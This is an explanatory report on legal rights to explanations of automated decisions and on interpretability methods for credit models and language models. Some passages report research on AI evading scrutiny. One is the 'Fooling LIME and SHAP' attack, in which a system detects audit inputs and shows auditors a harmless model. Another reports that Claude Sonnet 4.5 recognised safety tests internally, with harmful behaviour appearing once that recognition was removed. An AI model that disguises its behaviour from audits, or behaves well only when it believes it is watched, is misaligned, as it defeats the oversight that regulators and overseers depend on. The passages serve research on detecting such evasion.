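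Suppose a program suggests a different antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia. If it shows the doctor the treatment guideline, the patient's allergy and the kidney test behind the suggestion, she can review them and disagree. But if a neural network takes in 400 entries from the patient's record and displays only the drug's name and "87%", she can't review the basis for the suggestion, so the program counts as a medical device.

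The FDA interpreted the test in guidance issued in September 2022 and revised in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, how its algorithm works and how well it did in validation. It also recommends that the software alert the doctor to missing or unusual data in the patient's case. Software for urgent decisions generally fails the test, because the doctor has no time to review this information. Under the 2022 version, software that offered one recommendation instead of a set of options generally failed too. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

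An opaque model that fails the test can still be used in hospitals, but its developer has to follow the rules for devices, which for many products means giving the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling them. A developer can therefore either let the doctor check each recommendation or show the FDA that the recommendations are good. Lenders have no such choice under ECOA, so a bank that proved its network predicts defaults better than any scorecard would still have to give the applicant its reasons.

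The exemption has two weaknesses. It depends on what the developer intends the doctor to be able to do, so a developer can satisfy it even if busy doctors accept every suggestion. A program could also display a guideline that supports its suggestion but that the network never used. The doctor could then confirm that the antibiotic is a sensible choice, which may be all the patient needs, but she would not have reviewed the basis of the recommendation.

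### Colorado and California

ECOA covers only credit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies to employers, landlords and insurers, but only if they use a consumer report. Two states have passed broader rules, which companies must follow from 1 January 2027.

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 and has since repealed it. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, reports that the governor signed a less strict replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original law was due to take effect. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), noted at the time that a legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could also delay the new law.

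Colorado's amended AI law covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision about a person, so a bank cannot avoid it by having a loan officer weigh the score alongside other factors. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) defines the technology broadly enough to include anything that computes a score from personal data, so a simple scorecard could qualify. After an adverse decision, an employer has 30 days to describe the part the tool played, according to CFO Dive (2026). Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them and let them correct mistakes. In December 2026 the state's Department of Law adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company may decline a request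 for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

An applicant in Denver would therefore see all 20 facts about her and could correct a wrong income figure. But she would still need the federal letter to learn that the postcode mattered most.

California's rules, which the state's privacy agency finished in September 2025, are closer to Europe's. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs or health care. A person can ask for information about the system's logic, in enough detail to understand how it processed her data to reach its output about her. Companies may leave out trade secrets, and she has no equivalent of the European procedure in which a court or authority inspects them. California's privacy act also exempts data that banks handle under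 federal financial privacy law, so a refused borrower will usually have to rely on ECOA.

### The United Kingdom, South Korea and Canada

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR in February 2026. Companies may now take solely automated decisions on more legal grounds, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, contest the result and get a human to step in. Article 15 still gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". British courts may consider the ruling in CK's case but do not have to follow it, so a British applicant cannot be sure of an explanation as full as hers.

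South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, treats loan screening and hiring as "high-impact" uses. Companies that offer such systems must have a plan for explaining, as far as technically feasible, the final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Since March 2024, the country's privacy law has also given people a separate right to ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions.

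Canada's guideline for banks and insurers, E-23, gives applicants no right to an explanation. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises them, published the final version in September 2025, and it applies from 1 May 2027. Institutions must keep a record of their models, including AI models, rate each model's risk, have people other than its developers review it, and monitor it in use. Models that are hard to explain need closer control. The supervisor can ask for evidence that an institution has met these requirements.

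### A list, an account or a check

| Rule | What the law wants | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | An account of the procedure and principles actually applied | The person affected, on request | In force |
| US: ECOA and Regulation B | A short list of the principal reasons | The refused applicant | In force; the CFPB has withdrawn both circulars |
| US: Cures Act exemption | A basis that the professional can review | The clinician | In force; FDA guidance revised January 2026 |
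| Colorado | The role of the tool, the data used | The person affected | From 1 January 2027 |
| California | An account of the logic | The person affected, on request | Duties from 1 January 2027 |
| UK | An account of the logic | The person affected, on request | In force; rules on automated decisions changed February 2026 |
| South Korea | The result and its main criteria, where feasible | The person affected | In force; no fines at first |
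| Canada: E-23 | Evidence that the institution controls its models | The supervisor | From 1 May 2027 |

To produce a short list of reasons, an interpretability method only has to rank the input factors correctly. For the bank's network, it would have to put the postcode above income. An account of the logic like the one CK can demand also has to show how the data led to the result, so it may have to include the drop from 0.14 to 0.08. But the European right applies only on request and only to decisions that are automated in the sense of Article 22. An American bank must give its shorter explanation even if the loan officer made the decision himself.

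To check an AI recommendation, a doctor needs material she can compare with her own knowledge. A ranking of 400 entries in a patient's record would not help her much, even if it were perfectly faithful, but a guideline and a test result would. The human oversight provisions in the EU's AI Act have a similar aim, but they concern whether the overseer understands the system's capacities and limitations, not whether he can review the basis of each recommendation.

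The laws also differ on who bears the consequences when nobody can explain a model. Under ECOA and the GDPR, the company does, because it breaks the law each time it fails to give an explanation it owes. A medical developer can pay for clinical evidence instead of explaining its model. In South Korea, the applicant may bear the consequences, because the AI Basic Act does not require an explanation from a company that shows one was not technically feasible.

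## Can the standard explanation tools supply the reasons the law asks for?

The results of LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual search on a neural network are hard to check, because nobody can read the network to see whether they are right. It helps to try these tools first on a model that anyone can read.

Suppose a lender gives applicants 40 points for a low income, 30 for a missed payment, and 20 more for having both. It refuses applicants who score above 60. A woman with a low income and a missed payment scores 90, so the lender refuses her, and she asks why.

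### How the tools work

LIME builds a simple copy of the model that is meant to hold only for cases like hers. The program makes many altered versions of her file, runs each one through the model, and gives more weight to the versions that resemble the original. It then looks for a short list of factors, each with its own weight, that comes closest to reproducing the model's outputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write this as a search for the simple model *g* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

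$$\sum_{x'} \left[f(x') - g(x')\right]^2 \pi_x(x') + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the lender's model, *x'* is an altered file, π weights each altered file by its closeness to her file *x*, and Ω counts the factors *g* uses.

Her file has four possible versions. The score is 90 for the actual file, 30 with a better income, 40 without the missed payment, and 0 with both changes. If LIME weights all four equally, income gets 50 and the missed payment 40. If it ignores the version with both changes, because that differs most from her actual file, they get 60 and 50. Either setting is reasonable, and whoever runs the program chooses between them.

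SHAP uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint effort among the people who took part. The program starts from a comparison file, changes it into the applicant's file one factor at a time, and records how far the score moves at each step. Because the steps depend on the order, it averages over all possible orders. Compare her with someone who has neither problem and scores 0:

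- If income changes first, the score goes from 0 to 40 to 90, so income adds 40 and the missed payment 50.
- If the missed payment changes first, the score goes from 0 to 30 to 90, so the missed payment adds 30 and income 60.

On average income adds 50 and the missed payment 40. For a model with *d* factors, the attribution score of factor *j* is:

$$\Phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}, x) - v(S, x)\bigr]$$

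*S* is a set of factors that already have the applicant's values, and *v*(*S*, *x*) is the model's average output when the remaining factors take their values from the comparison group. The bracket is how much that average output changes when factor *j* also takes the applicant's value. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *j*. The attribution scores always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the comparison group's average score.

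The bank's network uses 20 factors, so each attribution score is a sum over 524,288 sets, and programs sample the sets or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Users must also decide how to fill in the remaining factors. The common version draws their values from the comparison group, ignoring the fixed factors, which can produce impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Another version draws only from people who match the applicant on the fixed factors, and can give different scores.

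A program that produces counterfactual explanations searches for the smallest change to the file that reverses the decision, and its user picks the rule for what counts as small. With a better income the woman would score 30, and without the missed payment she would score 40. The lender would approve her in either case, so it can truthfully give either her income or the missed payment as the reason it denied the loan.

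### The comparison decides the reason

SHAP has a similar ambiguity, although its output looks more precise. The woman's attribution scores change with the people the lender compares her to:

| Comparison | Average score of the comparison | Income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with neither problem | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| A group without missed payments, one in ten on a low income | 4 | 45 | 41 |
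| A group without missed payments, one in five on a low income | 8 | 40 | 42 |
| Someone with a low income and no missed payment | 40 | 0 | 50 |

Her principal reason is income in the first two rows and the missed payment in the others, although the model and her file are the same in every row. The missed payment becomes the principal reason once more than one in six people in the comparison group have a low income.

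A lender could defend any of these comparisons, even the last. A score of 40 is the highest this lender approves, and the people who get it have a low income and no missed payments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary lets American lenders compare refused applicants with applicants who barely passed, as these people did. A letter based on this comparison would not mention income.

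Each row is a correct answer to a slightly different question, so the lender has not lied. But none of the rows contains the rule that added 20 points to her score because she had both problems. An American lender may not need to disclose that rule, since it only has to give her a list of principal reasons. A European lender must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, which surely include the extra 20 points.

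### When the tools disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation tools on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree. One recalled two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against the denial.

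To measure the disagreement, the researchers then trained models on four datasets and explained the predictions with LIME, a general-purpose version of SHAP, and four tools based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. One dataset covered 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven facts about each and a risk label from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The researchers applied all six tools to a neural network trained on this data. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of tools, the two tools ranked the seven facts in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.

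The tools agreed even less on the German Credit dataset, which has 20 factors for each of 1,000 loan applicants. In both datasets, disagreement was at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression, a much simpler model. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on one task, identifying which regions of a photograph mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Part of this disagreement is harmless because the tools answer different questions. Gradient tools measure what a tiny change in income would do, while SHAP measures what separates the applicant from a comparison group. But the applicant sees only a list of reasons and can't tell which question it answers. Professionals also had trouble choosing between explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely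 on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite tool, or did not know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries to reduce the disagreement by making agreement between tools one of the goals in training the model, so that developers can set how much disagreement they accept. Lenders would then less often have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two tools can agree and both be wrong about the model. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) reviewed what European data protection, company and product liability law need from such tools in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* They concluded that current tools do not fully meet the needs of any of these fields, especially because most cannot guarantee that an explanation matches the model. They accept that agreement between several tools can be a sign of correctness,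 but note that there is no established way to resolve conflicts between them.

### Explanations that hide the model

The lender in the example chose among true answers, but Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest lender could make the tools report a false one. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered files, which often look unlike those of real people, and the attack exploits this difference.

They first built models that discriminated openly, one deciding on race alone with COMPAS data and another on sex alone with German Credit data. They then trained a separate model to recognize altered files. The system sent real files to the discriminatory model and altered files to a harmless one, which in the credit case looked at the size of the loan payments relative to income. A real applicant would therefore get a decision based on her sex, while anyone who examined the system with LIME would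 mostly see the harmless model.

LIME ranked a harmless factor first for every test case in the COMPAS data and for 91% in German Credit. The disguise worked somewhat less well against SHAP, moving race out of the top rank in 84% of the COMPAS cases and sex in 85% of the credit cases. In the SHAP version, the second model also misclassified some real files as altered, so in German Credit the disguised model made the same decision as the discriminatory one for only 80% of the test cases.

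A lender would have to build such a system on purpose, and anyone who counted its approvals by sex would notice something wrong. Still, the experiment shows that a clean SHAP report doesn't prove that a model doesn't discriminate. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a way to foil the attack. But in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude that post-hoc tools are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model reasons fairly, because observed inputs and outputs can't establish this without assumptions about causes. They give a proof sketch, not a full proof. Even if they are right, an honest bank can still use these tools to discover that its network relies on postcodes.

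### A lender need not cheat

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a lender can mislead applicants while making only ordinary, defensible choices about how to explain its decisions. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, where the people giving and receiving the explanation want different things. A refused applicant may use the lender's explanation to challenge the refusal, so the lender has an incentive to pick one that gives her no grounds to do so.

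With a common kind of opaque model on the German Credit dataset, there were more than 100 different counterfactual explanations to choose from for each applicant. The explanations also depend on the choice of model. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated from one model still worked on a second model that had made the same decision about her. On a medical dataset, researchers found it hard to tell the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

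Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision, so nobody can say which of two plausible explanations is correct. The points example supports the first claim, since even that simple model has two equally good counterfactuals. The second goes too far if it means that explanations can't be wrong. The bank told its applicant that her income was too low, and an engineer could refute that by raising the income in her file and running the network again. A statement about what would have changed the decision is either true or false of the model, and a single run with the changed input shows which.

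They reply that anyone allowed to run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly for discrimination and other faults. That is good advice for an inspector, but a refused applicant has only the bank's letter. The law has also changed since 2022, when they could argue that the GDPR contained no general duty to explain and that other kinds of transparency might serve its aims better. Since the Court of Justice's ruling in CK's case, a European lender that makes automated decisions has had to explain them, however thoroughly someone else tests its model.

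### Why complexity defeats a single explanation

Two of the same researchers later helped make the argument mathematically. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what someone learns about a model from an explanation of one decision. Before the applicant gets the explanation, she knows her score and perhaps what kind of model the bank uses. Many models of that kind would have given her the same score. The explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation.

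"Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions" calls an explanation informative only if the models consistent with it are, as a family, less flexible than the models that were possible before. It measures flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well a family of models can fit random labels. By this standard, counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is a smooth function. SHAP is uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions.

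The proof for counterfactuals uses the fact that a smooth function can pass through any finite number of points. An applicant who learns that one altered file would get the loan knows the model's decision on that file, but the model could still decide any other file either way, and might refuse someone whose savings are a few euros higher. Explanations become informative if the applicant also knows that the model is simple, for example that it is a shallow decision tree or that a small change in the file can only change the score a little.

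The paper says that post-hoc explanations in their current form would hardly be appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act, but that depends on what the applicant wants to know. If she plans to save money and apply again, she needs to know how the model treats files other than the one in the letter, and the theorem shows that she cannot learn this from the letter. If she suspects discrimination, she needs to know about this decision. "With a postcode across town you would have been approved" can be enough for her and her lawyer to contest the refusal, even if it reveals nothing about how the model treats anyone else, which is what the theorem concerns.

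### Explanation Cards

In the 2026 paper that describes the 32-year-old who saves for two years because of a bank's letter, Günther and colleagues propose a remedy. Whoever provides an explanation would attach a card that states in plain words how far the explanation holds and which conclusions would be mistaken.

Their sample card for a refused loan uses a decision tree trained on a German credit dataset from the days of the Deutschmark. It discloses:

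- the decision and a counterfactual: the applicant has no savings, and should open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks
- the conditions: this works for any amount above 100 Deutschmarks, as long as she does not open a checking account
- what makes no difference: her housing and any other loans
- what might upset it: a change in her job or in the number of people who depend on her
- who else gets the same advice: applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings

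The card's condition about the checking account is useful because few people would guess that opening one could lose them the loan, and an ordinary counterfactual would not have shown this. Günther and colleagues also prove that a counterfactual is informative in their sense if it comes with a region in which it stays valid.

Their SHAP card is for a doctor whose software predicts heart disease. In one example, the SHAP scores for age rose with age among 50 patients similar to the one being assessed, so a doctor would naturally conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for this patient if he were older. When the researchers raised only his age, his predicted risk fell, because the contributions of his other factors also changed. The card plots the largest and smallest change in the prediction as age varies. If the gap between them is wide, the doctor knows not to use the SHAP scores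 to infer how a change in age would affect the prediction.

The authors suggest that cards could help developers meet their duty under Article 13 of the AI Act to make a system's output interpretable, and help deployers prepare explanations under Article 86. They have not yet tested with users whether the cards prevent misunderstandings. For some models, the card may mostly show that a counterfactual holds only in a region too small for anyone to aim for. The loan card is easy to produce partly because it describes a decision tree, whose limits a program can read off directly. For a large neural network, the bank would have to find and prove those limits some other way.

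Cards also let the lender choose which reason to give. In the points example, the lender could truthfully write on the card that a higher income alone would have got the woman the loan, without mentioning that a clean payment record would also have been enough.

### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that lenders and courts should give up opaque models instead of trying to explain them. She calls post-hoc explanations "misleading and often wrong" (quoted in Günther et al., 2025). She argues that an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model itself. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and an applicant cannot know whether hers is one of them.

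In credit, the obvious candidates are additive models, in which each factor contributes points regardless of the other factors. The scorecards lenders have long used are additive. Newer versions let a factor's points follow a curve, so that a very short and a very long credit history can both count against someone. In the paper on cards, Günther and colleagues point out that SHAP doesn't have the trouble with age in additive models, because each factor's attribution score depends only on that factor.

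The lender in the example could switch to such a model easily. Its own rule isn't additive, since a missed payment costs 30 points on a good income and 50 on a low one. But suppose it drops the extra 20 points and charges 50 for a low income and 40 for a missed payment:

| Applicant | Original points | Additive points | Decision under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0 | 0 | Approve |
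| Missed payment only | 30 | 40 | Approve |
| Low income only | 40 | 50 | Approve |
| Both | 90 | 90 | Refuse |

The lender would make the same decisions and could print the whole model in one sentence of the letter. The woman would still have two counterfactuals, and the principal reason would still depend on the comparison used, as it did with the American scorecard in the last section. These problems matter much less when she can see both numbers and the limit of 60, because she doesn't need a tool to select a reason for her and the lender has little room to pick a convenient one.

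The switch has a drawback if the lender also uses the score to set interest rates, because people with one problem now look slightly riskier than they did. Researchers disagree about whether simpler models generally predict less well. Krishna and colleagues take the common view that complex models often predict better, which is why people want to explain them instead of replacing them. Rudin disputes this for tables of meaningful facts, such as incomes and payment records. One of her examples is a short list of rules using only age, sex and past offenses, which predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. This shows that COMPAS was needlessly secret and complicated, but it doesn't show that a few rules can match the best possible model.

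Bordt and colleagues provide some incidental support for Rudin. They trained a linear model and a random forest, an opaque model made of many decision trees, on a diabetes dataset. The two performed about equally well on new cases and agreed on 94% of them. A linear model and a random forest also had similarly low error rates on a breast cancer dataset. But these are small medical datasets, and a complex model has more patterns to find in a bank's data, with its millions of records and hundreds of factors, so the results don't show what a particular bank would lose by using the simpler model. The bank can find out by training both kinds of model on its own past loans and comparing how many defaults each would have missed. If the difference is small, the bank has a weak case for keeping a model it cannot explain.

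A lender using a readable model can still mislead, because it chooses the factors and can pick one that stands in for race, such as postcode. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate than post-hoc explanations, but they knew of no research that had tested this where lender and applicant have opposing interests.

The strongest reply to Rudin is that her case depends on having data in a table. Nobody has a readable model that can do what a large language model does with text. A language model that reads an applicant's letter or bank statements works from thousands of words whose meanings depend on each other, rather than a list of 20 facts that can each be given points. An additive model that deducted a fixed number of points for the word "missed" would penalize an applicant who wrote that she had never missed a payment.

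The standard tools' rankings also matched less often on text. Krishna and colleagues tested the tools on a small language network that sorted sentences from news articles by topic, and compared the 11 words each tool ranked as most important. For most pairs of tools, the two rankings had the same word in the same position less than a tenth of the time.

A bank can avoid part of the problem by using the language model only to extract facts from the documents, such as monthly income and the number of missed payments, and leaving the decision to a scorecard. A refused applicant could read the scorecard and correct a wrong figure. But if the language model had described her earnings as "irregular" because she is self-employed, and the scorecard took off points for that, she could see how many points she lost but not why the model used that word.

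## What can now be read from inside a large language model about one decision?

If a bank's language model calls a self-employed woman's earnings "irregular", the bank can delete the sentence about her freelance work, run the model on the rest of her letter and see whether the word disappears. Even if it does, the word could reflect invoices that vary from month to month, or a link the model learned in training between her trade and people who do not repay. Neither has to appear in her letter or in the model's answer. Interpretability researchers look inside the model for such unstated steps, in the numbers it computes between reading and answering.

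### Finding concepts in the numbers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Each of the model's many layers uses the activation to compute an update and adds that update to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, so the activation for "earnings" can include information from an earlier invoice. MLP layers, which resemble the bank's small network, process each token separately. The model uses the activation at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

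A probe is a simple formula fitted to these activations. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 loan applications, half of them from self-employed people. She records the activations as the model reads each one, then fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups. Given the activations for a new application, the probe outputs a probability that the applicant is self-employed. If the probe is accurate on applications it was not fitted to, the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it in its decision. Researchers must also choose in advance which property a probe will look for.

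Sparse autoencoders need no such list in advance. Single units inside a model rarely correspond to one concept, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over many of them. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each activation *x* as a sum of a few:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is the pattern for internal feature *i*, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is how active that feature is, which is zero for almost all features. Training reduces the gap between the activation *x* and its copy and penalizes using many features at once, so each activation is represented by a short list of active features.

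Researchers label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) could check their labels for features involved in addition, because they knew every possible case, and they found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labelled one feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can check a label such as "unreliable borrower" that thoroughly.

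Features can also be narrower than the concept a lawyer cares about. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released by the AI company Anthropic in October 2024, completed with the word "during". No single feature was active for all twelve. Someone looking for a "self-employed" feature might find one for freelance designers and another for taxi drivers, but miss the one that affected the decision.

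### Connecting the concepts

A list of active features doesn't show which of them led to the answer. Attribution graphs are meant to show this for one prompt and one output token. To build them, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic first trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the MLP layers' outputs from their inputs. They then replaced those layers with the transcoder's features, which produced a model that behaves roughly like the original but computes with features people can label. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token.

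The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely next tokens, and error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Each arrow carries a number, the activity of the feature it starts from multiplied by the strength of the connection:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

The values on the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for freelance work has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature for unsteady income, so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. A feature for a late invoice adds 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and one for a long-standing client subtracts 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The total is 2.6, and without the freelance feature it would be 0.6.

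These graphs are too big to read, so the researchers prune them. For one short prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym, a version with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87 out of 1, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 scored 0.58. These scores measure how much is lost as the explanation gets shorter. The Court of Justice left open in CK's case how much a short explanation may omit.

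The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers suppress or add a feature in the original model and run it again. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed "Texas" features as a step between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers suppressed these and activated "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it had simply memorized the sentence.

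### A diagnosis from prompt to answer

The same paper traces a case much closer to a professional decision. The prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were mildly raised. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the one other symptom the doctor should ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine (proteinuria). The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, but both answers are signs of it.

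Lindsey and colleagues found internal features for a patient's pregnancy and for each of her symptoms. These activated a group of features that in other contexts respond to the word "preeclampsia" or to discussions of the condition. The pregnancy features contributed most to this activation, followed by the blood pressure features, and the remaining symptoms contributed much less. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further signs of the condition, including the two the model was most likely to name. Lindsey and colleagues also found weaker evidence of an alternative diagnosis, in features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts.

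Next they suppressed the preeclampsia features and ran the same prompt. The features for signs of preeclampsia became inactive, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This is better evidence than a change to a random word would have been, because an intervention that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to produce an answer that fits the other diagnosis on the graph.

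The experiment confirms the step from preeclampsia to the question about her eyesight. It does not confirm that pregnancy counted for more than blood pressure, which rests on the graph alone. A doctor could check that by changing the prompt, for example by giving the patient a normal blood pressure. How much all this is worth depends on who asks:

| What someone needs to know | What the trace supplies |
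|---|---|
| Which facts counted most, as in an American refusal letter | A ranking, with pregnancy first and blood pressure second, not yet tested by intervention |
| How the facts led to the result, as in CK's case | One intermediate step that an experiment supports; the rest of the route is incomplete |
| Which change in the facts would have changed the answer | Nothing directly; someone has to edit the prompt and run it again |
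| Whether the model treats similar patients the same way | Nothing, since the graph covers one prompt |
| Whether the advice is medically sound | Nothing, though a doctor who sees "preeclampsia" can judge for herself |

The last row matters for the American exemption for software that a doctor can check. A tested internal step is part of the model's computation, whereas the network may never have used the guideline that the software displays. The doctor would still want the guideline, because a model can use the concept of preeclampsia in an intermediate step and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

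Lindsey and colleagues call the case simple, with textbook symptoms, and warn against using such tools to trust medical answers without a human expert. A harder example in the same paper supports the warning. The prompt described a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the swollen ankles and breathlessness, as expected. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage of blood to the heart, also contributed to the suggestion, but hardly any of the listed symptoms fed into them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses or been influenced by the danger of one of them, so any explanation given to the man would have been incomplete.

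### Putting activations into words

Research in 2026 has looked for ways to read activations without drawing a graph each time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which takes an activation and returns a ranked list of the words that activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later.

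To build the lens, they measured how a tiny change in the activation at one layer would change the last layer's activations, at the same token and all later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 passages:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

In this formula, *h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>* is the activation at layer ℓ and token *t*, and *h*<sub>final,*t'*</sub> is the last-layer activation at token *t* or a later one. Multiplying a new activation by *J<sub>ℓ</sub>* and applying the model's final step gives every word a score. The averaging removes effects specific to one passage and leaves the model's general tendency to produce each word.

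When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" showed that the model had recognized it was being tested. Deleting those representations sometimes brought out harmful behavior not otherwise seen, which an inspector who has only the transcript of a clean test could miss.

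Researchers can check the lens in much the same way as a graph. They can swap the parts of an activation that correspond to two words, or delete one, and see whether the output changes as it should. *J-Space*, a walk-through on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, so people outside Anthropic can at least try the method.

The lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues also report that most internal features lie outside the part of the activations it reads. When the part it reads was suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, though it struggled with more complex reasoning. A bank that searched the lists for "foreign" and did not find it would have learned very little, because a judgment the model makes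 automatically might never show up as a word.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the single-token limit by scoring phrases against an activation. One of its checks changes the activation but keeps the same candidate phrases. If the ranking did not change, the scores would depend on the phrases and not on the model being read.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues proposed in 2026, describe activations in whole English sentences. One model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recreate the activation from the description alone. Researchers train the two together and reward the verbalizer when the recreated activation is close to the original. They also use this closeness to test the description.

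A description can do well on that test without being faithful, in this report's sense of the word. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. For example, the verbalizer might write "a storm at sea" whenever an applicant's income is unsteady, and the reconstructor might learn to turn that phrase back into the right activation. The reconstruction would be accurate, but a loan officer who read the description would learn nothing true from it.

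Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a similar warning themselves, according to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026). That paper also scores descriptions with a reconstructor that was not trained alongside the verbalizer, which should catch a private code because the separate reconstructor could not decode it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises a different problem. Its verbalizer starts as a copy of the base model it describes, so the two share learned associations. If the verbalizer describes an applicant as "worried about money", that may come from the activation for her application or from what the base model learned about loan applicants in general. The paper does not separate the two.

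A few tests are more convincing because the correct answer is known. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a method that describes in words how an adapted model's activations differ from the original's. When models had been adapted to conceal a secret word, the method revealed it in most cases. In detecting models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, it beat a baseline that used only the models' behavior but did worse than the best specialized methods. An inspector could use a similar method to find out what a bank changed when it adapted a general model to its own lending.

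*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test of whether descriptions of a small open model's activations reveal the native language of people writing essays in English. The writers have nine native languages among them. The test is relevant to discrimination law because a lender's model that detects an applicant's native language from her letter has a close substitute for her national origin. Like a probe, a description that names the language can show that the information is present in the activations, but only an intervention can show whether it affected the decision.

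### How often it works and what it costs

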